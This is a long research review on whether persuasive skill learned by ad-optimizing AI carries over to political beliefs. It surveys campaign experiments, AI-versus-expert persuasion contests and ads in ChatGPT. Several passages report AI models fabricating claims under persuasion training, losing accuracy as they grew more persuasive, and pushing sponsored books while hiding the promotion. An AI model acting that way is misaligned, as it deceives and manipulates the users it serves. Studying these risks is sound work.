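1. The buyer is nearly indifferent between the options. Two editions of *Emma* contain the same novel, while most voters clearly prefer one party.
2. The stakes are low. A disappointing paperback costs a few pounds, so it isn't worth much thought.
3. The buyer can act at once. The order button is next to the ad, whereas a voter who changes sides in September has to wait until November.
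4. The choice says nothing about which group the buyer belongs to. Changing party can mean disagreeing with one's family and friends.
5. The buyer hears little on the other side. Nobody campaigns against the cheaper edition.
6. The change doesn't need to last. The shop keeps the money even if the buyer has forgotten the ad by evening.

### One push, two people

A simple model shows how much the first difference matters. Let u be how much more a person likes option A than option B, relative to the random influences on the choice, such as mood or which book is nearer. The logistic model, which AdLlama's reward model also uses to compare two scores, gives the probability that the person chooses A:

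P(A) = 1/(1 + e^−u)

An indifferent person has u = 0 and chooses A half the time. A firm opponent of A might have u = −4 and choose it 1.8% of the time. If a persuader adds 0.3 to u for both, the indifferent person's probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 57.4%, and the opponent's from 1.8% to 2.4%.

The persuader was equally skilled both times and multiplied each person's odds of choosing A by about 1.35 (e^0.3). But the first person's probability of choosing A rose by 7.4 percentage points and the opponent's by 0.6, a twelvefold difference. Moving the opponent by 7.4 points would take a push of about 1.7, nearly six times as strong as the original 0.3.

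Testing whether sales skill carries over to politics takes far more people when they already hold firm views. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting the push takes about 720 people per group if they are indifferent, but about 8,700 if they are firm opponents. Researchers who tested a sales-trained model on 1,000 committed partisans per group would probably detect no effect, even if the model's skill had carried over completely.

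AdLlama, a model trained to write ads, raised click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, which corresponds to a push of about 0.065 on the same scale if we treat all the readers as alike. A push of that size would take an undecided voter from 50% to 51.6% and a firm opponent from 1.8% to 1.9%. Nobody has shown that AdLlama could have even this small an effect in politics.

However, firm preferences can't fully explain why political persuasion is weak. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided, 45% firmly support a candidate (u = 4) and 45% firmly oppose the candidate (u = −4). A push of 0.3 toward the candidate would still raise the candidate's vote share by 1.2 percentage points. Real campaigns seem to achieve much less per contact.

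### How little political campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns' letters, phone calls, home visits and ads. Contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of about zero on voters' choice of candidate. The best guess was one extra vote per 800 people contacted, and the most optimistic reading was one per 175.

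To check whether voters had just ignored the leaflets, Kalla and Broockman ran nine further studies with an organization whose canvassers talked to people face to face. The average effect was again zero. Rival campaigns didn't cancel out a real effect either, because they would have had to know which voters the researchers had randomly chosen for contact and respond only to those.

Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a campaign, voters have already heard everything they care to remember and decide most of the rest by party label. The exceptions support this explanation. Campaigns persuaded people in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to rely on. Early contact in general elections also persuaded voters, by about three points excluding one study with very noisy results. But these early gains faded in the only two experiments that tested whether they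 lasted.

Finding the right voters helped much more than talking to all of them. In a policy brief, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organization used experiments early in the campaign to learn which kinds of voter were persuadable, then concentrated on those. In one state, this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition, though the method worked only in some elections. Advertising platforms are very good at this sort of search, but finding persuadable voters doesn't make the canvassers any more persuasive.

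Political ads also have small effects when researchers make sure people watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of 49 real campaign ads, or a car insurance ad as a control. The campaign ads moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

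Under the logistic model, independents should be easier to move than party supporters. Coppock and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but their test was too imprecise to settle it. The estimated gap in voting intentions between independents and Republicans was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 2, so a gap of four points is compatible with the data.

Campaigns can do somewhat better by testing their ads, as shops do. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 ads that mostly Democratic campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average ad moved voting intentions by 0.8 to 2.3 points right after viewing, depending on the type of election. Ads often did 50% better or worse than average, and in simulations campaigns benefited from spending more than a tenth of their advertising budget on testing.

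But the campaigns could not have learned much for next time. Features thought to make an ad persuasive, such as attacking an opponent or making people angry, barely predicted which ads worked. Features that went with success in the 2018 congressional and state races no longer did so in 2020. If lessons about political ads don't even carry over from one election to the next, what a model learns from selling novels will probably be of little use in politics. The tools for testing and selecting messages would be just as useful there, however, and that may be a more realistic worry than a model that has learned a universal trick for persuading people.

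### Conversations with people who had made up their minds

Settled beliefs are not always hard to change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against their own version of the theory, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%. The effect was still there two months later and appeared even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed also fell.

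The published figures contained mistakes. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that some reported values were hard to reproduce. The researchers told Retraction Watch that the findings held up in a reanalysis. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses cover 2,044 believers, and the effect is still about 20%.

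Later studies make it unlikely that the result was a fluke. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also work when people think they are talking to a human. *Just the facts*, an experiment on 1,297 people that varied the conversations in eight ways, found the effect in most versions. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the finding to beliefs with deep religious and ethnic ties. These studies share authors with the original one, so evidence from a separate group is especially useful. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) provide it in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which also found an effect.

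The conversations weakened beliefs more often than they overturned them. A 20% reduction takes someone from 80 to 64 on the belief scale, so they still believe the theory. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made this point to Science News and added that the longings that draw people to conspiracy theories remain.

AI can also move people's views of candidates. Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about 10 points. These effects are much larger than those of ordinary campaign contact, but participants had agreed to a long conversation, and few voters would have one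 with a campaign.

A chatbot can weaken a conspiracy belief even though a canvasser can't change a vote. One likely reason is that the chatbot's arguments were new to the person. A voter in late October has heard the case against their candidate many times, but someone who believes the moon landings were faked may never have met a person who could answer their particular points about the shadows in the photographs. If so, having already heard the best arguments against a belief makes people harder to persuade than holding the belief firmly does.

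Costello and colleagues' chatbot was also arguing for something true. That should be some comfort, but perhaps not much, because inaccurate claims did well in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with human experts.

### Loans, medicines, donations and subscriptions

Some commercial decisions are more like political ones than like buying a paperback. A large loan has high stakes, and the borrower lives with it for years. But signing takes minutes, and few people hear anyone argue against a particular lender. If a sales-trained system could get careful borrowers to accept worse terms, that would be much better evidence of dangerous persuasive skill than millions of extra book sales.

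A seriously ill person has every reason to think hard about a medical product but may be unable to judge the evidence. In the elaboration likelihood model, the central route, in which people weigh the arguments carefully, requires ability as well as motivation. A frightened patient may therefore rely on a white coat or a confident tone despite caring a great deal about the decision.

People can donate because they believe in a cause or just to end a conversation with a friendly stranger at the door. AI systems have raised real donations in experiments, but a single gift doesn't show whether the donor's view of the cause has changed. A customer has to agree to a subscription only for a moment, because the payments then continue through inertia until the customer cancels. Political persuasion would have to change someone's mind lastingly to have a similar effect.

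### Which differences would stop the skill from carrying over?

Three of the six differences mostly shrink the effects that researchers measure. When people have strong preferences, the same push produces a smaller measured change, as in the logistic example. A delay before people can act gives the effect time to fade. Opposing information leaves even a skilled persuader with less to add. None of these makes a sales-trained system less skilled, and it could show its full ability where they are absent, as in an obscure local referendum where people have heard little and vote the same day.

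The other three barriers give better reasons to expect skill to stay narrow, because they affect what a system learns in training. When stakes are low, a system is rewarded for using cues such as famous faces, which had no effect on the students who were choosing a razor. A system rewarded within seconds of a click isn't trained to change someone's mind for months. Selling paperbacks also teaches it nothing about persuading people who would lose friends by agreeing with it. This last barrier is probably the least certain, given the results on antisemitic conspiracy theories.

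These barriers are much lower for a sales agent that spends half an hour discussing a loan or a car. It has to answer objections, and its customers think about what it tells them. If its developers also penalize cancellations and refunds, training rewards persuasion that lasts at least until the refund period ends. Such an agent is more likely than an ad writer to learn skills that are useful in politics.

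The choice of political question matters a great deal when testing whether sales skill transfers to politics. If a sales-trained model fails to change votes in a presidential election, that is only weak evidence that its skill is narrow, because skilled human canvassers fail too. It would be much stronger evidence if the model couldn't beat a copy without the sales training on a ballot measure that voters have barely heard of.

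## Where have AI systems been shown to out-persuade people?

In text conversations about public policy, general-purpose AI models have out-persuaded champion debaters, professional canvassers and every other group of people that Hackenburg and colleagues tested them against. Their four experiments comparing AI with human experts used 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments measured opinions and the fourth measured donations. Some companies have compared AI sales agents with human staff, but none seems to have published a similar result about beliefs.

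### The contests with experts

In the opinion experiments, participants typically chatted for about 14 minutes with a randomly assigned partner about one of ten British policies. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were instructed to argue from facts and evidence. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

The researchers helped the human debaters by letting them choose the ten policies they expected to argue best and paying them for about eight hours of research. The debaters also competed for a top prize of £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. The table gives each group's effect on agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points.

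| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary panel members | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best of 1,154 amateurs over four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About nine years of competition on average | 8.3 | 4.6 |
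| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About eight more hours of preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Experience made little difference among the human persuaders. Champion debaters moved opinion only about one point more than amateurs who had won an online tournament, and the canvassers did no better than those amateurs. The AI beat all of these groups by at least four points, which counts against the skeptics' view that extra skill soon stops making persuasion more effective, although the small differences among the humans fit that view.

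Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the human average hid a few gifted people who matched the AI. They made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. Their statistical model pulls extreme individuals toward the group average, so they also ran the comparison without that adjustment. Three estimates then beat the AI by a nominally significant margin, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

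The AI also persuaded more of the participants who initially opposed the policy. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

Coaching let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they gained only one point, which could be due to chance.

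### Better arguments, or just more of them?

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To see whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

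If the AI's advantage had come from a hidden psychological skill, such as finding the one sentence that wins over a particular person, much of it should have survived this restriction, because such a sentence can be short. Participants' ratings also suggest that information mattered most. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered their sense of being understood by only about 7 points.

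The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue, for whom more of the claims were presumably new.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five afterward. The restricted AI made well over twice as many and only tied with them, so the debaters apparently persuaded more per claim.

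It is also unclear why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument the listener cares about. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, much as uninvolved readers rely on the number of arguments in an ad. The experiments can't separate these explanations. The last is the most worrying because false claims would persuade people just as well as true ones.

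More text brought sharply diminishing returns. Multiplying the average number of replies by their average length gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the coached debaters. The AI wrote nearly seven times as many words, but its effect was only about 40% larger. Reading 1,900 words at a typical speed takes about eight minutes, which is already more than half the conversation, so people would soon run out of time to read an AI that wrote even more.

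An ad headline has room for only one or two claims, so a model trained to write headlines gets no practice at making many claims, which gave AI its lead over people. A chatbot that answers shoppers' questions could use the same advantage.

The restricted AI's tie with coached champions is not reassuring, because the champions had spent weeks preparing and a company could run thousands of copies of the AI at once.

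### Real donations, and the conditions that favored the AI

For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

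The stakes were low, since participants were giving away money they had only just received. The canvassers also had to type, though they usually talk to people. This experiment didn't test an AI restricted to human speed, so nobody knows whether the lead in donations would disappear under that restriction too. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

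All four experiments paid participants about £12 an hour to take part in a conversation. A voter who gets a political message at home can ignore it, and few would read 1,900 words about planning policy without being paid. The partners were also strangers, so the results may not apply when the persuader is a doctor or friend whom the listener already trusts.

Some of the platform's rules probably slowed the human persuaders down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser who could paste in prepared answers might have done better. If volume explains the AI's lead, the lead should also shrink in spoken conversation, because people talk much faster than they type and listeners can't take in 294 words at once.

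### Training on measured persuasion

The models in these contests had no special training in persuasion. In their earlier British conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did use people's measured responses to make models more persuasive, which is the closest laboratory counterpart to a platform's closed loop. It had four steps:

1. Participants rated an opinion before and after talking to an AI.
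2. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how persuasive a reply would be.
3. In new conversations, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies to each message, and the software sent the one that the reward model scored highest.
4. New participants rated their opinions before and after, which showed whether the method worked.

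The reward model selected replies without changing the model that wrote them. It was trained only on the first wave of conversations, so there was only one round of feedback.

Selecting replies raised the effect of a small open model, with eight billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with a good set of conversations whose effects have been measured could therefore turn a model that runs on a laptop into a fairly strong persuader.

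On average, though, selecting replies with a reward model increased open models' persuasiveness only about as much as telling a model to use facts and evidence, and more than giving it personal data. Selection and the instruction can be combined, since the reward model chose among replies written under the same instruction. OpenAI's later refinement of GPT-4o increased persuasiveness more than any of these methods, and outsiders can't see what the company changed. A developer may therefore make a model more persuasive while training it for something else.

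Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.5 points.

The gains in persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points in the open models, and OpenAI's refinement of GPT-4o lowered it by about 13. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

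Lying doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. The researchers told one large model to make up information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims when the reward doesn't depend on whether the claims are true.

### Do changed opinions lead to action?

The contests measured opinions in one set of conversations and donations in another, so they can't show whether the same methods work for both. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured opinions and actions in the same people. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war and the welfare of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name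 and email address.

Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also increased donations to the organizations behind the petitions. No human persuaders took part, so the experiments show that AI can get people to act, but not that it does so better than a person.

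The AI models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that led to the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. With only 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range for eight strategies is wider. Random error in each estimate also pulls the measured correlation toward zero.

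The finding about information is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But signing rose by about 12 points with that instruction and 13 without it. In the second experiment, giving facts was the least effective strategy for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

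Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but it got most of its extra signatures from people who already did. Campaigners call getting existing supporters to act "mobilization".

Conversion optimization often resembles mobilization. A bookshop can earn a lot by getting people who half want a novel to order it today. The same skill in politics would get sympathizers to donate or sign petitions without changing anybody's views. A model trained on sales could therefore fail every test of whether it changes political beliefs and still be very useful to a campaign.

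### Where the ability appeared first

The results published so far support Jack Clark's account, in which general-purpose models become persuasive first and advertisers adopt the ability afterward. But an ad-writing model could have developed the ability earlier without a published result. Meta, Alibaba and Baidu have published gains in clicks or conversions without testing whether their ad-writing models change beliefs, so their papers would not show whether one of those models had become unusually good at political persuasion.

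Hackenburg and colleagues released their results and analysis but kept most of the transcripts private. They explain that the transcripts often contain personal data, and that someone could train persuasive models on transcripts marked with persuasion scores. Advertising platforms already hold similar records of clicks and purchases.

### The missing experiment

The direct test, described earlier, is to measure how persuasive a model is about beliefs unrelated to anything it has sold, both before and after conversion training. No published study seems to have done this with human listeners.

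The contests and the petition study suggest two ways to make the comparison more informative. Researchers could compare the trained and unchanged copies with a third, trained on the same ads with the winners and losers shuffled, to control for the way any extra training can change a model's writing. They could also let participants sign a petition about the policy they had discussed.

Each copy should have some conversations with no set length and others at a fixed length. If a copy's lead disappears when the lengths are equal, that would mean the training had mainly taught it to say more. If a copy gets more signatures but doesn't change more opinions, that would suggest it had learned to mobilize people. The researchers should also check the factual claims and survey participants again months later.

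Under the same assumptions as for the repeated-training test, a study would need about 1,900 people per copy to detect a gain of 2.3 points, the amount that reward-model selection added to open models. It would need nearly 28,000 per copy to detect a gain of 0.6 points, as with models that companies had already refined. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would reduce both numbers.

The nearest attempt came from Adobe. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) trained a model on tweets from company accounts. They assembled 1.57 million pairs in which an account had posted similar content twice and one version got more likes. They report that the model's skill carried over to marketing blogs and to logical arguments, but in the argument test the model only predicted whether arguments written by other AI models had changed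 readers' opinions.

That result still matters because a good predictor can pick the most persuasive of several drafts, as the reward model did in the British experiments. It suggests that what platforms learn about choosing messages might be useful outside advertising, even if their ad writers' skill is not.

Other studies have tested systems on a different task but have not measured the effect on people's beliefs. *PersuaRL* (2026) tested a system trained for insurance conversations on a negotiation benchmark, but does not claim that the system's persuasive skill carries over to every setting.

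Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found that fabrication learned in one persuasion task can carry over to others. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them for raising an AI juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Against a stubborn juror, the models went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. They also fabricated more when selling house viewings and giving nutrition advice, although they hadn't been trained on either task.

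Penalizing dishonest and coercive tactics cut their use by more than half, but the models then gained much less persuasive power. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that deception also rose with persuasive success in simulated markets and elections. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Simulated listeners may be easier to fool than people, or fooled by different things, so these figures are a reason to check for the problem in real systems, but they don't estimate its size.

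Outsiders could run a rough version of the missing experiment now by training an open model on the Adobe team's tweet data and having it discuss policy with paid participants. If the training made the model clearly more persuasive, that would be strong evidence that persuasive skill carries over from marketing to beliefs. Finding no gain would prove much less, because the model would have learned from likes on tweets rather than from purchases or conversations. A better test would use a model trained on real purchases or sales conversations, which would require a company's help.

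## What changes when advertising moves into AI chatbots?

AI persuaders beat human experts in long conversations, but most ads are only a line or two of text. In February 2026, OpenAI started showing ads alongside conversations in ChatGPT. How much this adds to advertisers' power depends on whether they can influence the chatbot's answers or only what appears beside them.

### Three designs

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a novel to read on holiday, and a publisher has paid to promote one. The company behind the chatbot could arrange this in three ways:

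- Labeled ad: the chatbot answers as it would have anyway, and an ad for the publisher's novel appears below the answer.
- Paid ranking: the chatbot recommends five novels and describes them evenly, but the publisher's novel comes first.
- Sponsored advice: the company instructs or trains the chatbot to favor the publisher's novel, so the answer praises that one and is lukewarm about the rest.

A labeled ad doesn't benefit from the model's persuasive skill. Paid ranking benefits from some of the trust people place in the chatbot, but only sponsored advice uses the model's persuasive skill on the publisher's behalf.

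It also matters whether the company instructs the model to sell or trains it to. An instruction only directs persuasive skill the model already has, and the company can delete it at any time, whereas training on sales could add skill that carries over to other subjects.

### How ChatGPT's ads work

ChatGPT shows labeled ads. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It also said it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because they can't see how OpenAI instructs and trains the model.

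The first ads in ChatGPT appeared on February 9, 2026, for logged-in American adults using the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system matches ads to the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Users can turn personalization off, and free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages a day. Advertisers see totals, such as the number of clicks, but not anyone's conversations.

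OpenAI's rules keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. If the filters work, they keep ads out of many of the conversations in which a skilled persuader could do the most harm. Ads can still appear in conversations about money, and financial services' share of American ad spending on ChatGPT rose from 2% in April to 13% in September, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail: Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*.

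Digiday's *Advertisers are flying blind on ChatGPT ads* reports that ChatGPT advertisers at first had to commit at least $250,000 and pay $60 per thousand impressions. By May, OpenAI had removed the minimum and let advertisers pay per click, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the ad business at an annualized rate of $1 billion. In October, its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

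Many of them evidently stopped. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports an analyst's estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October. The business is also still tiny compared with its rivals. A billion dollars a year is about 0.4% of Meta's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and a little under a dollar per weekly ChatGPT user.

### What does conversion-optimized bidding optimize?

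OpenAI added conversion-optimized bidding in July 2026. (The only source for the exact date, July 24, is a vendor's blog post, Saffron Edge's *ChatGPT Ads Got a Real Bidding System*.) An advertiser chooses one kind of conversion, such as a purchase or sign-up, and the most it is willing to bid for one. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that the system predicts how likely a conversion is and uses the prediction to set the advertiser's bid in each auction. OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but the simplest version for an advertiser who pays per click would be

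bid per click = maximum bid per conversion × P(conversion | click)

Suppose a language school will pay up to $100 for a new student. A woman tells ChatGPT that she is moving to Lisbon in March and speaks no Portuguese. A man asks it to translate a menu. If the ad system predicts that 4% of clicks from people like her lead to a sign-up, and 0.2% from people like him, it bids $4 for her click and 20 cents for his.

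The bid then enters what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If the school's ad has a relevance of 0.9, its score for the woman is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. A travel insurer that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.6 scores 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. The school wins and pays 3.0/0.9, or about $3.33, if she clicks.

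Ad targeting changes who sees an ad and when, but not the wording of the ad or of ChatGPT's answer, so conversions can rise a lot without either becoming more persuasive. Records of who bought something presumably improve the next predictions, but this closed loop trains the model that picks the ads, not the one that talks to people.

The optimization loop would shape ChatGPT's answers if OpenAI also rewarded the model for ad revenue. OpenAI could do this without telling the model to sell anything, for example by testing two versions of ChatGPT and keeping the one whose conversations earned more from ads. That would be a serious warning sign and would contradict OpenAI's promise.

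Predictions of who will buy could become very good, because people tell a chatbot much more than they type into a search box. OpenAI advertises this, saying that users explain what they want, what matters to them and what constraints they face. A lender's ad could appear just when someone is most worried about a bill, even if the lender learns nothing about any individual. As with Facebook ads, the system is skilled at finding buyers, but here it has the buyer's own description of the problem.

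Some of the reported gains will also come from how conversions are counted. Advertisers who pay per impression can optimize for purchases by people who saw the ad but never clicked, and OpenAI warns on its help page that choosing to pay by click "will lower your conversions". Some of those extra conversions would have happened without the ad. OpenAI and several measurement companies have started piloting tests that compare regions to estimate how many conversions the ads cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*.

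### Are the ads selling much?

Advertisers' first results varied, and many were poor. Adthena, which sells software for managing search and ChatGPT ads, collected results from 30 large brands between July and September. It reported that 52% struggled to recover their spending, 26% matched or beat their Google ads, and 22% had mixed results. Search Engine Journal, citing Business Insider for these figures, notes that Adthena gave little detail on how each brand measured its returns or which Google campaigns it used for comparison.

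The sample is also very small. Even if the 30 brands had been chosen at random, the true share of struggling brands could be anywhere from about 34% to 70%. The sample wasn't random, because the brands had chosen to share their results. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of brands out of 30. They would fit 27 or 23, so a few brands may be missing from the count.

Comparisons with Google are also hard to interpret because companies have spent years tuning their Google campaigns, and many of the people who click a Google ad have just searched for the company by name. eBay found that most of those people would have arrived anyway. A working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, also described by Search Engine Journal, has better data, with full sales tracking from 102 advertisers' websites. In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 of revenue,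 compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. These figures don't include what the advertisers paid for each visit or how many sales the ads caused.

Other reports are mixed. Modern Retail's *Why ChatGPT ads won’t likely impact holiday sales in a major way* quotes an executive at Measured, which works with OpenAI to measure the ads' effects, as saying results had generally been "pretty bad". But Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves* reports that during the early pilot, one agency's client found the ads nearly as efficient as Google search ads that didn't rely on its brand name.

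Very small tests provide little evidence. TechCentral.ie describes a Canadian marketer who spent $415 on three campaigns and found no interested buyers. At $4 a click, that would buy about 100 clicks. If 2% of clicks normally led to a sale, the chance of no sales would still be 13%.

One bankruptcy lawyer's campaign brought in up to 20 conversions a month at a low cost. After two months, none of the people who converted had become a paying client, because the lawyer didn't take their kind of case. A system that optimized for these conversions would have got steadily better at finding people with cases the lawyer didn't take.

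OpenAI's shortage of good conversion data weakens the argument that chatbot companies will soon have a powerful loop of this kind. Digiday's *OpenAI's measurement gaps are keeping ChatGPT ads budgets at test level* reports that many advertisers' lawyers reject OpenAI's terms for tracking conversions. At one agency, the lawyers for almost every client did so. Another agency received completed forms from its ads, but ChatGPT still showed no conversions two weeks later. OpenAI has far more conversations than any advertiser could buy, but it often doesn't learn which ended in a purchase.

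These results give some reason to doubt that placing an ad in a chatbot makes it unusually effective. They provide almost no evidence about how well sponsored advice would sell, because labeled ads don't use ChatGPT's ability to persuade. A one-line ad below the answer could earn a poor return even if sponsoring the answer itself would earn a very high one.

### The pull toward the answer

Advertisers seem to care more about the answers than about the ads. The co-founder of Oakpool, a marketing agency, told Search Engine Journal that his clients ask far more often about earning a place in ChatGPT's answers than about buying an ad. In *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*, Constantin (2026) quotes Hila Gil-Dotan, the marketing chief of a company that runs comparison websites. She thinks a mention in the answer is usually what shapes the decision, though nobody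 reports how often a brand gets one. If she is right, a company that sells only the space below its answers is turning down a lot of money.

OpenAI says it still turns this down, but the ads have moved closer to the answers. AdExchanger reports that they first appeared in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label. The newest version has no box, and its label is off to one side. OpenAI told AdExchanger that people "shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad".

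OpenAI also wants people to be able to ask an ad questions before they buy. In September it began testing business-sponsored agents with a few American advertisers, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. People who use these agents would presumably get sponsored advice, as they would from an agent on a retailer's own site. A clear label would at least tell them who was paying for it. The risk is greater if people trust the agents as they trust ChatGPT, which may have been helping them with private problems for a year.

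Gemini writes the ads that Google has announced for its AI search results, and fits them to the conversation. An ad could then respond to what the person has just said, giving the sponsor some of the benefit of a conversation even if the answer next to it stays neutral.

### The sponsored-book experiment

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested paid ranking and sponsored advice on 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant picked one of 5,495 Kindle titles to receive afterward. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen).

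Each time a model searched the catalog, it got five matching books, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. Sponsored books therefore suited participants no better than the others, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

The detection score in the table is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

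| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made paid ranking only 4.4 percentage points more effective, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34.4 points, with no significant differences among the five models. None of the models had special training in selling, so a company could get this effect by giving an existing model a few lines of instructions. This fits Jack Clark's account, in which general-purpose models develop this ability first.

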